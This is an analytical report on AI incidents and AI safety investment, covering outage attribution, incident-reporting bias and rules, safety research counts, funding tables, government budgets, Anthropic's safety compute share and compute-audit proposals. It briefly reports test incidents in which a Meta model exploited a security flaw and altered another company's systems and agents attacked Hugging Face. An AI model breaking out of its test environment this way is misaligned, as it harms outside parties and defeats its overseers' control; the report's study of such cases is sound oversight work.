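Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

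The outages may be indirectly connected to AI, because organisations are hurrying to repair flaws that AI has found, and a hasty repair can break a working system. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA outage to this kind of work. To count it as an AI incident, an investigator would have to show that AI found the flaw and that staff would otherwise have repaired it more slowly and safely. For the other outages, timing alone is very weak evidence of a connection to AI.

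### Reporting bias and mandatory reports

An incident becomes public only if someone notices it, connects it to AI and decides to disclose it. Suppose victims notice 50 per cent of incidents, investigators recognise AI's role in 20 per cent of those, and organisations disclose 30 per cent of the ones recognised. Only 3 in 100 incidents would then become public. If better monitoring helped victims notice 80 per cent, the public count would rise by 60 per cent even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

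Companies that search their test runs most thoroughly can look the most dangerous because they find more incidents. Anthropic's first three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 test runs it searched, or about 1 in 23,500. To compare Google or Meta with Anthropic, researchers would need to know how many runs those companies checked and how thoroughly. Many cases get little attention. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

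Public databases can add their own errors. The OECD's monitor has at least two entries for the Meta case, so counting entries would count the incident more than once. AI wrote the summaries for both entries, and they differ on the harm done. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) records no damage, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) records harm to property because the model altered another company's systems.

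Mandatory reporting could fix several of these problems. A regulator could set one definition of an incident, give each case a single number, and require companies to state how many test runs they searched. A deadline would have prevented Google's four-month silence. In August 2026, a U.S. Senate letter about the Meta case called for federal disclosure obligations, along with standards for testing and containment.

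What a reporting rule covers would depend on how it defines an incident. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Most of its categories involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify. The cryptographic weaknesses might not count as an incident under most definitions, because no system failed and nobody attacked anything. A government that wants early warning of such discoveries would need a separate rule requiring companies to report dangerous abilities they find in their own models.

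A legal duty could also make outside investigations more independent. METR acknowledged that it had considered, while editing its Hugging Face report, whether criticism would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It said this influenced some of its decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back. They would still learn little about criminals who run downloaded models on their own computers, so governments would also need reports from victims.

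## Research papers, staff and outside money devoted to safety

Charitable funders gave about $555 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These sums exclude AI companies' own safety spending. Charitable funding is far larger than it was a decade ago, but investors put more than 500 times as much into US AI companies in 2025. Little of the charitable money seems to be meant specifically for protecting democracy, and since 2025 the US government has closed or shrunk several offices that defended elections.

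### Safety's share of research papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) keeps the research almanac that Bengio and colleagues used for their estimate of 1 to 3 per cent. ETO trained a program to identify safety papers in a large collection of English-language research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety papers between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2 per cent of all AI papers. Safety research grew by 312 per cent over that period, but its share stayed small because other AI research grew too.

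ETO has since added data for 2024. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives no new figure for safety's share of AI research, but a rough calculation from ETO's other figures puts it at just under 3 per cent. In ETO's newest tables, authors at US organisations contributed to 11,829 safety papers between 2019 and 2024, 21 per cent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety papers worldwide. Nearly 200,000 papers on AI in medicine made up roughly 10 per cent of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI papers. The increase in safety's share from 2 per cent may not be real, because the calculation uses rounded numbers and ETO also changed how it sorts papers into fields.

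Safety papers are rare, so even a small error rate can greatly distort the count. If the program wrongly labelled 1 per cent of the other 1.94 million papers as safety research, it would add about 19,000 false positives, a third of the total. ETO acknowledges that the program produces some false positives and calls its numbers estimates.

ETO's definition is also very broad. It covers research on making AI systems do their job with few harmful side effects, so a paper on why a medical scanner's software fails in a new hospital counts as much as one on deceptive chatbots. But public policy research usually doesn't count, and ETO specifically excludes papers on how widespread AI might destabilise governments, so political science research on AI and democracy may not be in the total.

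Safety research rose from 0.3 per cent of the papers accepted at the main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract, using a narrower definition of safety than ETO's, with separate categories for fairness, truthfulness and general reliability.

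Most of the gap between 3 per cent and 8.3 per cent probably comes from timing. From 2019 to 2024, 585 of the 31,566 papers accepted by the three conferences (1.9 per cent) were about safety. The share rose to 6.1 per cent in 2025. ETO's data stop just before this increase, so the familiar figure of 2 per cent is out of date, at least for the leading conferences.

The conference papers on safety cover some topics much more than others. Of the 2,328 accepted since 2019, 657 are about interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Only 55 are about testing for dangerous abilities, 26 about policy and governance, and 3 about biological risks. The true imbalance is probably smaller, because researchers publish a lot of this work elsewhere and some biological results are too dangerous to publish.

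The best count for China comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that tracks safety research on frontier models only. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 papers a month over the previous half year and named 11 key research groups. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives Concordia's newer figures of about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, with 28 key groups. A conference deadline can inflate a single month's count, but it is unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold rise in two years.

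Concordia's count can't be compared with ETO's because Concordia uses a much narrower definition and has no matching total for all Chinese AI research. The count also doesn't measure funding. Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities. The writer Nick Corvino, quoted in EconoTimes, thinks independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Chinese charities report donations for scientific research as a whole, without saying how much supports AI safety.

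### How many people work on safety

By one rough estimate, about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety worldwide in 2025, around 600 in technical research and 500 in policy and other roles. The estimate comes from listing safety organisations and company safety teams and finding or guessing the size of each. For 2022, the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated about 400 people, with a plausible range of 200 to 1,000. If both estimates are right, the field grew by about 40 per cent a year, and at that pace it would have reached about 1,500 people in 2026.

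This method misses researchers whose employers are not known for safety work. Among 954 safety papers from the 2026 conferences, only 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. If each of the other 804 had two authors who were missing from the staff count and appeared on no other paper, that would add about 1,600 people, more than the whole estimate for 2025. Many of them probably spend only part of their time on safety, so simply adding the two numbers would be wrong.

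The estimate of 1,100 is therefore best read as the number of people in dedicated safety jobs. Several thousand people probably do some safety research. Both numbers are small for a technology that more than a billion people use, but a head count cannot show whether these people are working on the right problems.

### What charitable funders give

The table lists the main funders' gifts for 2025 and their expected gifts for 2026. Many of the figures are estimates from public information.

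| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | About 20 | About 20 |
| Total | About 555 | About 1,790 |

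Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It provided 72 per cent of the 2025 total. If the forecasts are right, its share will fall to 56 per cent in 2026. This is mainly because of Longview, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

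The 2025 column is more reliable than the 2026 one, though its total may be too low because Coefficient's $400 million includes only grants it has made public. Longview's $350 million is based on the assumption that it will move as much money in the second half of 2026 as in the first. If it moved nothing more, the total would fall by about $175 million. The OpenAI Foundation has announced $130 million in grants, and the $250 million listed for it is a guess at how much of its planned $1 billion for all causes will go to what it calls AI resilience. That programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of AI models.

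Some of the money is also counted twice. Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, which then makes its own grants. Lightcone Commons gets its initial funding from several donors, including Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who also pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But even if every dollar from Lightcone and the four smaller funders came from another funder in the table, the 2026 total would fall by only about 2 per cent. Overlap with Longview could matter more, because the total would fall by 10 per cent if half its money also appeared in another row.

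Adding the funding that recipients announce to the totals that funders report would cause a larger error, because some money would be counted twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research group's main supporters. Their shares of that money should already be in their own totals.

Critics of AI safety groups have produced larger totals. Fortune (2025) described research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies organisations that campaign for strict AI regulation. Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion to a few donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it will do the most good. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, cited this work to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new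 tally under the headline "Nearly $3 Billion".

The new tally combines money that donors have already given with money they are expected to give. For the funders in the table, 2025 gifts and 2026 forecasts add up to $2.3 billion, and three-quarters of that is forecast. Neither of Weiss-Blatt's totals measures yearly spending, so they should not be compared with one year of AI investment. But Weiss-Blatt is right that a small group of donors provides most of the money, which is a weakness of the field whatever one thinks of its aims.

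Much of the money pays for laboratory-style research, which does little to sway public opinion. Curi counted $48 million in election spending by safety groups and donors. Adding it would raise the 2026 total by less than 3 per cent.

Total safety funding in 2025 was probably more than ten times the 2020 level, though the growth rate is uncertain because estimates define safety differently. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites a total of about $9 million for 2017, about $40 million from effective altruists alone for 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord's range of $10 million to $50 million for reducing AI risk in 2020.

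### Government budgets and bills

Congress gave CAISI, the US office that tests advanced models, up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Roll Call reported that in June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to make the office permanent and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. He then withdrew the proposal, saying nobody could yet know how much CAISI would need.

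An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must separately provide the money each year. CAISI could therefore receive less than $20 million in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, even if Obernolte's bill became law. The bill also limits how many technical experts CAISI can hire. Obernolte offered, then withdrew, an amendment to remove that limit too.

Britain gives UK AISI about £66 million a year, or roughly $88 million. That is nearly nine times CAISI's budget, though Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's. The comparison somewhat understates US spending, because American intelligence agencies and the armed forces also study the risks of AI and do not publish most of what they spend. CAISI is still the US office whose work most resembles UK AISI's, and its budget would not pay for many of the specialists whom frontier companies also want to hire.

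President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, could lead to more spending. At its first meeting in October 2026, it commissioned a report on AI's risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity and on the control of AI models, according to Hashim and Irwin. It also asked the Pentagon official Emil Michael to set up a way of reporting incidents. Neither request counts as spending until an agency pays for the work.

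Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three larger proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. One, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. A regulator with these powers would need far more staff than CAISI has, but new duties would not by themselves provide the money to hire them.

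Other government spending is harder to classify. The committee that approved Obernolte's CAISI bill also voted 29 to 0 to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, which gives university researchers access to data and compute. Roll Call quotes Obernolte's hope that they will use it to develop "safe and trustworthy AI". Some surely will, but others will use it to make models more capable, so counting its whole budget as safety investment would exaggerate the government's effort.

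### Cuts to election defence

While funding for AI safety grew, the US government cut back its defences against foreign interference in elections. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which investigated covert campaigns by other governments. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps states protect their voting systems, put election staff on leave that month. In March it ended about $10 million a year in funding for programmes that warned state and local governments, including election offices, about cyberattacks.

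In April 2025 the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. In August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced plans to dissolve the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its main functions elsewhere. The center coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on influence operations.

Officials defended the cuts by arguing that some of these offices had censored Americans and others duplicated existing work. Many former officials and researchers rejected the censorship charge.

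These offices protected against some of the harms that people fear from AI, but a count of safety investment would not show their loss because none of them was an AI safety programme. The $10 million a year that the cybersecurity agency withdrew in March equals CAISI's budget for 2026.

### How much of the money concerns democracy

No funder in the table publishes a figure for protecting democracy from AI. The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme does not list elections among its subjects. Macroscopic funds work on reason and democracy, but separately from its work on AI safety. By one rough estimate, less than 5 per cent of the whole field's spending goes to "epistemic resilience", which means protecting people's ability to find out what is true. If that share also applied to the charitable funders, they would have spent less than $28 million on it in 2025.

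Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the disinformation office he closed had cost more than $50 million a year. If both figures are roughly right, closing it removed more money than AI safety funders spend on the whole subject. The office worked mainly on audiences abroad, so US voters did not lose $50 million worth of protection. But the comparison shows how little AI safety money there would be to replace even one government programme.

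Charitable spending on these risks could look smaller than it is for two reasons. Foundations that support local news or voting rights also help a democracy withstand harms from AI, but nobody counts their grants as AI safety. Some technical research also protects democracy without mentioning it. For example, a better method for finding secret loyalties in a model would help prevent both a coup and a loss of control. Anyone adding up the spending would have to assign a grant for that work to one risk, divide it arbitrarily between the two, or count it twice.

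National security probably receives a larger share of funding than democracy, since cybersecurity, biosecurity and tests for dangerous abilities are all among funders' stated priorities. Defence ministries also have budgets for defending against attacks, while nobody has a comparable budget for resisting a leader who misuses AI. Work to prevent concentration of power is unusually hard to fund because the government would be paying for limits on itself.

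### Comparing outside funding with AI investment

Private investment in US AI companies reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Large US technology companies spent over $300 billion on infrastructure that year. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it for AI. Private investment and infrastructure spending overlap because AI companies use investors' money to rent computers in the technology companies' data centres, so the table lists them separately.

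| Safety funding | AI investment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable funders, 2025: $555 million | US private investment, 2025: $285.9 billion | 515 to 1 |
| The same, plus yearly budgets of UK AISI and CAISI: about $650 million | US private investment, 2025: $285.9 billion | 440 to 1 |
| Charitable funders, 2025: $555 million | Large companies' infrastructure, 2025: over $300 billion | At least 540 to 1 |
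| Charitable funders, 2026 forecast: $1.79 billion | Four companies' capital spending, 2026 plans: about $650 billion | 360 to 1 |
| CAISI alone, fiscal 2026: $10 million | US private investment, 2025: $285.9 billion | 28,600 to 1 |

A reasonable estimate of the ratio of AI investment to outside safety funding is a few hundred to one. Including Chinese and European investment would raise the ratio, and including public research grants for safety would lower it. If the 2026 forecasts hold, outside safety funding will have grown faster than investment in data centres for at least one year.

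Campaigners often quote much larger ratios of investment to safety funding. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigns for safer technology, has popularised the figure of 2,000 to 1 and attributes it to Stuart Russell. Others say 10,000 to 1, but that figure is usually quoted without the two sums behind it, so its origin is hard to establish. With $285.9 billion of investment, a ratio of 2,000 to 1 would mean $143 million of safety funding, and 10,000 to 1 would mean less than $29 million. The charitable funders alone gave about four times the first amount and 19 times the second.

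Ord's range for safety spending in 2020 includes $29 million, so dividing recent investment by that old estimate could give a ratio of around 10,000 to 1. Counting only one small government budget would give a ratio at least that large, as CAISI's row shows. Neither method fairly represents safety funding in 2025 or 2026.

Even the ratio of 515 to 1 overstates the imbalance in research effort, because much AI investment goes to serving customers and the safety total leaves out work inside the companies, which employ many of the field's researchers. The ratio is still useful for judging independence, since people who want to check the companies' claims without taking their money have about $1 for every $500 that investors put into the industry. How much they should have depends on the size of the danger and on what more money could achieve.

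### Limits on spending more

Safety funders have sometimes struggled to spend what they had. Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical safety research at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers, due partly to the difficulty of hiring qualified people, had limited its giving. When his team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding. This was before the large increases of 2025 and 2026, so the shortage of projects may have eased as more researchers entered the field.

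There is probably still a shortage of grantmakers. The funders in the table employ about 109 people to work on AI safety, or about one for every $16 million they are expected to give in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has only two such staff for an expected $250 million. Grantmakers with that much to give away will tend to make a few large grants to established groups, because checking a hundred small applicants takes far longer. New organisations and unusual ideas could therefore struggle to get funding even while total funding triples.

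Hiring researchers is slower still. Funding is forecast to rise by about $1.2 billion from 2025 to 2026. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, including management and office space, that would pay for about 4,000 more people, nearly four times the estimated number in dedicated safety jobs in 2025. Universities and training programmes cannot produce that many in a year, so some of the money will have to be spent later, on higher salaries or on something other than staff.

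Safety researchers could spend a lot of money on compute. The three METR researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack used free model access worth about $22,000 per person per day. A hundred researchers working at that rate for 220 days would use nearly $490 million worth. This is a high estimate, because few projects need to read tens of thousands of messages between agents. But as AI does more of the research, spending will be less limited by a shortage of people, and safety groups without an AI company's computers will need more money to keep up.

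The government faces similar limits. Obernolte could not say how much money CAISI needed or how many experts it should employ. If its budget grew tenfold in one year, CAISI might struggle to spend the money well. It could grow faster by paying outside groups to run some of its tests. A gradual increase would also make sense, as long as Congress committed to it early enough for CAISI to recruit.

### Donors who depend on AI companies

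Much of the expected growth in funding depends on the value of AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a forecast by Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, which would let founders, employees and early investors sell theirs. The $40 billion covers giving to every cause, but if 1 per cent went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, as much as Coefficient gave in 2025.

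Some current donors are already exposed to AI share prices. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares, and both Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic. A donor who owns $10 billion of AI shares and gives away 5 per cent of their value each year would give $500 million in the first year. If the share price then halved, the donor would give only $250 million in the second, and a safety group that had hired staff based on the first grant might have to dismiss them.

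The need for safety work might not fall along with AI companies' share prices. There would be less to worry about if shares fell because AI had stopped improving, but if they fell because competition had destroyed profits, companies might cut their own safety teams just as outside funding ran out. Funders can reduce this risk by selling shares early and paying for several years of work in advance. Advance funding would also help researchers leave secure jobs.

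The dependence could also affect what donors support. A person whose fortune is in Anthropic shares may sincerely want the company watched closely but still be reluctant to pay for a campaign to halt its training runs. Stan points to Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient and was one of the two groups that OpenAI asked to study its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Nothing suggests that the grant influenced Redwood's findings. But if most outside investigators came to rely on fortunes made in AI, the public would have reason to question their independence.

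Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* describes the policy writer Anton Leicht's argument that AI safety should broaden its funding and its approach before the new money arrives. More donors would help only if their wealth came from different sources, since ten people with shares in the same two companies would all have less to give after a crash. Public money depends less on share prices but more on who wins elections. It is currently too small to fill the gap, because CAISI would need 40 times its 2026 budget to match what Coefficient alone gave in 2025.

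## What AI companies devote to safety

Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6 per cent of its AI research compute in one week of July 2026. This is the clearest public figure for safety effort inside a frontier company, but it excludes the compute used to serve customers and depends on Anthropic's own judgement of what counts as safety.

### One week in July

Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate does not include salaries.

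A single week can also be unusual. Suppose a company normally uses 6 units of compute a week on safety and 94 on other research. If a large training run adds 100 units one week, safety's share falls from 6 to 3 per cent, even though every safety project continues as before.

Anthropic is also unrepresentative of the industry. Its founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements over safety, and it promotes itself as a careful developer. Its rivals may well devote less to safety, though one that defines safety more loosely could still report more.

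Sources disagree about what one of the published figures measures. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research used about 12 per cent of Anthropic's research compute in the same week, which would be twice safety's share. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, lists the 12 per cent as safety's share of AI-led research. If that is right, safety makes up a larger share of AI-led research than of research as a whole.

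Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Total compute is verifiable because chips are expensive and hard to hide, but the purpose of each job is much harder to verify. Park explains that outsiders would need Anthropic to publish its category definitions with the figure, and would have to take a random sample of jobs and rerun the program Anthropic uses to classify them. Evaluators from several outside organisations could do this check, since Anthropic plans to let them work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

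### Adding customers to the total

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of what share of its compute goes to safety. Gan uses them to show that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38 per cent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 per cent in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62 per cent and 73 per cent respectively, went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

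The table assumes that research took exactly 73 or 62 per cent of compute and that the July safety share applied throughout. The last row assumes that research took half, based on an estimate for OpenAI in 2025 cited by Gan.

| Total | Assumed research share | Safety share | Other compute per hour of safety compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research compute | Not needed | 6% | 16 hours |
| All its compute, first half of 2026 | 73% | 4.4% | 22 hours |
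| All its compute, 2025 | 62% | 3.7% | 26 hours |
| All compute, if research took half | 50% | 3% | 32 hours |

The two middle rows are probably too high, because free users and internal use took some of the compute that the table assigns to research. Gan's shares also measure dollars rather than computing hours, which would matter if Anthropic runs research on more expensive chips than it uses for customers.

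### Anthropic's share filing

The accounts come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

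If 73 per cent of that paid for research and 6 per cent of the research was for safety, Anthropic spent about $390 million on safety compute in six months. A full year at that rate would exceed the $555 million that charitable funders gave the whole field in 2025. The calculation extrapolates from one week to half a year, so the true amount could easily be half or twice as large.

As Gan quotes it, the filing describes Anthropic's compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. Safety is not one of these four categories, so an investor who saw only them could not tell whether safety research had grown or shrunk. Gan instead takes the safety share from the July estimate.

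Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Gan adds that the company signs most of these contracts for several years, well before it uses the chips, so the sum cannot be compared with one year's budget. If safety kept a 4.4 per cent share, it would eventually receive about $35 billion of this compute. But a contract for chips does not reserve any of them for safety. The commitments are also about six times the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic has on hand, and the company will have to earn much of the difference, which gives it a strong reason to favour work that brings in revenue.

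Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty gives them some room to spend on safety but doesn't require them to spend a minimum amount.

### Other companies and their staff

Outsiders can estimate how much compute a company has much better than they can estimate what the company uses it for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. Its estimates include all the compute each company uses for research, training and serving customers.

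Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Both shares include an unspecified amount of safety work. Concordia AI's count of Chinese safety research does not show what companies spend either, because it tracks papers and most of the research groups it follows are at universities. Without comparable figures from Anthropic's rivals, nobody can say whether its 6 per cent is high or low for the industry.

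Staff numbers are another way to compare companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a March Bloomberg opinion column, suggests that the people working on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". That implies a few hundred people, since a large airliner carries 300 to 400 passengers. Olson calls the estimate of company staffing rough, and compares investment in safety roles to a rounding error next to spending on making AI more powerful.

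A few hundred is plausible, given the separate estimate of about 1,100 people in dedicated safety jobs worldwide in 2025. But any such count depends heavily on whom it includes. Suppose a hypothetical company has 5,000 employees, of whom 100 belong to teams with "safety" in their names and another 300 are engineers who spend a third of their time building safeguards. Safety would account for 2 per cent of its staff if only the named teams were counted, or 4 per cent if the engineers' time were included.

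### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

OpenAI once promised a much larger share of compute than Anthropic reports. In July 2023 it set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI pledged the team 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

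The words "up to that date" limited the promise to a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had in mid-2023. If the team had received that amount and kept it while the company's total capacity tripled every year, the team's share would have fallen to 6.7 per cent after one year, 2.2 per cent after two and 0.7 per cent after three. A reader who remembered only the headline could have believed for years that OpenAI was spending a fifth of its compute on safety.

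The team did not last long enough to test this. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that it never came close to receiving 20 per cent.

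OpenAI continued to do safety research elsewhere, so the end of one team does not show that its total effort fell. But OpenAI set no yearly schedule for the pledge and did not publish how much compute the team had received. Outsiders learned of the shortfall only when people left the company and talked about it.

### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade companies. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The existential safety area covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that is much more capable than people.

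| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company in the index scored above a D for existential safety. The index usefully grades three Chinese developers, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, on the same scale as American ones.

The grades reflect practices, published plans and openness, so they don't measure how much companies spend on safety. A company could raise its grade by publishing a policy it already had, while spending almost nothing. Some of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. In the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), companies could skip the questions on whistleblowing. Anthropic responded to that section by referring readers to its transparency website and saying it expected to publish more soon.

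The institute is also not neutral. In 2023 it called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, and a company that opposes such a pause may think the institute's experts grade too harshly. Harsh grading would lower the grades more than it would change the ranking, because the same experts assessed every company.

### Work that serves both purposes

Sorting research into safety and capability is difficult because the same project often helps both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer, began partly as safety research. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The method then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A company could therefore reasonably count the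 early work as either safety research or product development.

Making models more capable can also make them safer. A programming agent that understands a company's database better is less likely to delete records by mistake. The same skill would help it break into someone else's database, so the net effect on safety depends on who uses the agent and for what.

In one part of Gan's model, a regulator must fix how a company divides its compute before learning how safety research works. If customers can later use all the compute that research frees up, the best fixed rule can leave the risk of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than the division an informed regulator would have chosen. Knowing in advance whether safety work also advances capability would remove that gap, but knowing whether safety research was unusually unproductive would not reduce it.

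If safety research overlaps with product research, it also speeds up the development of better products. Moving compute into it then delays those products less for customers, so the regulator could have justified requiring more of it. This result applies only to the 13 sets of assumptions Gan tried, but it suggests measuring the overlap is worth some effort.

### Two ways to draw the line

The two proposals from November 2026 for defining capability work address different concerns. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that a law or voluntary agreement could use to slow AI progress. It should be hard to evade, cover enough work that cutting that work would slow progress substantially, and be clear enough that experts mostly agree on how to classify a given project.

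Westover and Sheffield exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development from "capability work." Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all of these requirements, but they reject that option because it would stop companies from moving compute into safety and discourage companies from serving the public. They think wide access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what AI can do. They would consider dropping the exemptions if they proved too hard to judge. They pay little attention to projects that use little compute, since misclassifying those hardly changes the total.

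Dean and Larsen's rule covers anything that improves capabilities. They care less about the exact boundary, as long as companies cannot use the compute outside it to make large advances. If a company later trains on some of its customers' conversations, Dean and Larsen also count the compute that produced those conversations towards capability. In their hypothetical company, this adds 2 per cent of all compute to the 64 per cent that already goes to capability research.

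The choice of definition can change a safety share a lot. Suppose a company uses 6 per cent of its research compute on projects to make models more honest, and two-thirds of that compute goes to projects that also make the product more useful. Dean and Larsen's rule would exclude those dual-purpose projects, leaving a safety share of 2 per cent. A definition that counted all the honesty work would give 6 per cent. Anthropic's July figure could also change with the definition used.

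### Auditing compute use

Dean and Larsen also propose a way to check what companies report. A company would record every job its chips run, with the type of chip, the hours used, the person or agent responsible, and the code and data involved. AI and human reviewers would then classify the jobs. The company would publish the share in each category, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify the figures.

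Hours on different chips can't simply be added together, because chips differ in speed. If a company ran safety research for 100 hours on old chips and capability research for 100 hours on chips four times as fast, safety would get half of the hours but only a fifth of the computing. Dean and Larsen propose converting all hours to a common unit and publishing the conversion rates.

Each report would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classified as outside capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10 per cent of the compute classified this way were really used for capability work, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one such project. If only 2 per cent were misclassified, the chance would be 45 per cent. Readers would still have to recognise from its description that the project was capability work.

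Dean and Larsen conclude that the basic version of the scheme would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown. A company could run research on outside computers that are missing from its records, or describe capability work as something else. Auditors also could not read the conversations of customers who have asked the company not to keep their data. With extra safeguards, Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat.

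A 6 per cent error would be tolerable for checking a slowdown, which in their example cuts capability work from 66 to 20 per cent of compute. But if the 6 per cent refers to all compute, it is larger than the whole safety effort at a company like Anthropic, and the audit could miss a doubling of safety research.

Dean and Larsen want companies to report first through the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later through financial statements or another channel with serious penalties for false claims. They expect the threat of liability to make chief executives personally check the numbers. Regular reports would have exposed a shortfall in OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge within weeks.

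### Safety as part of ordinary development

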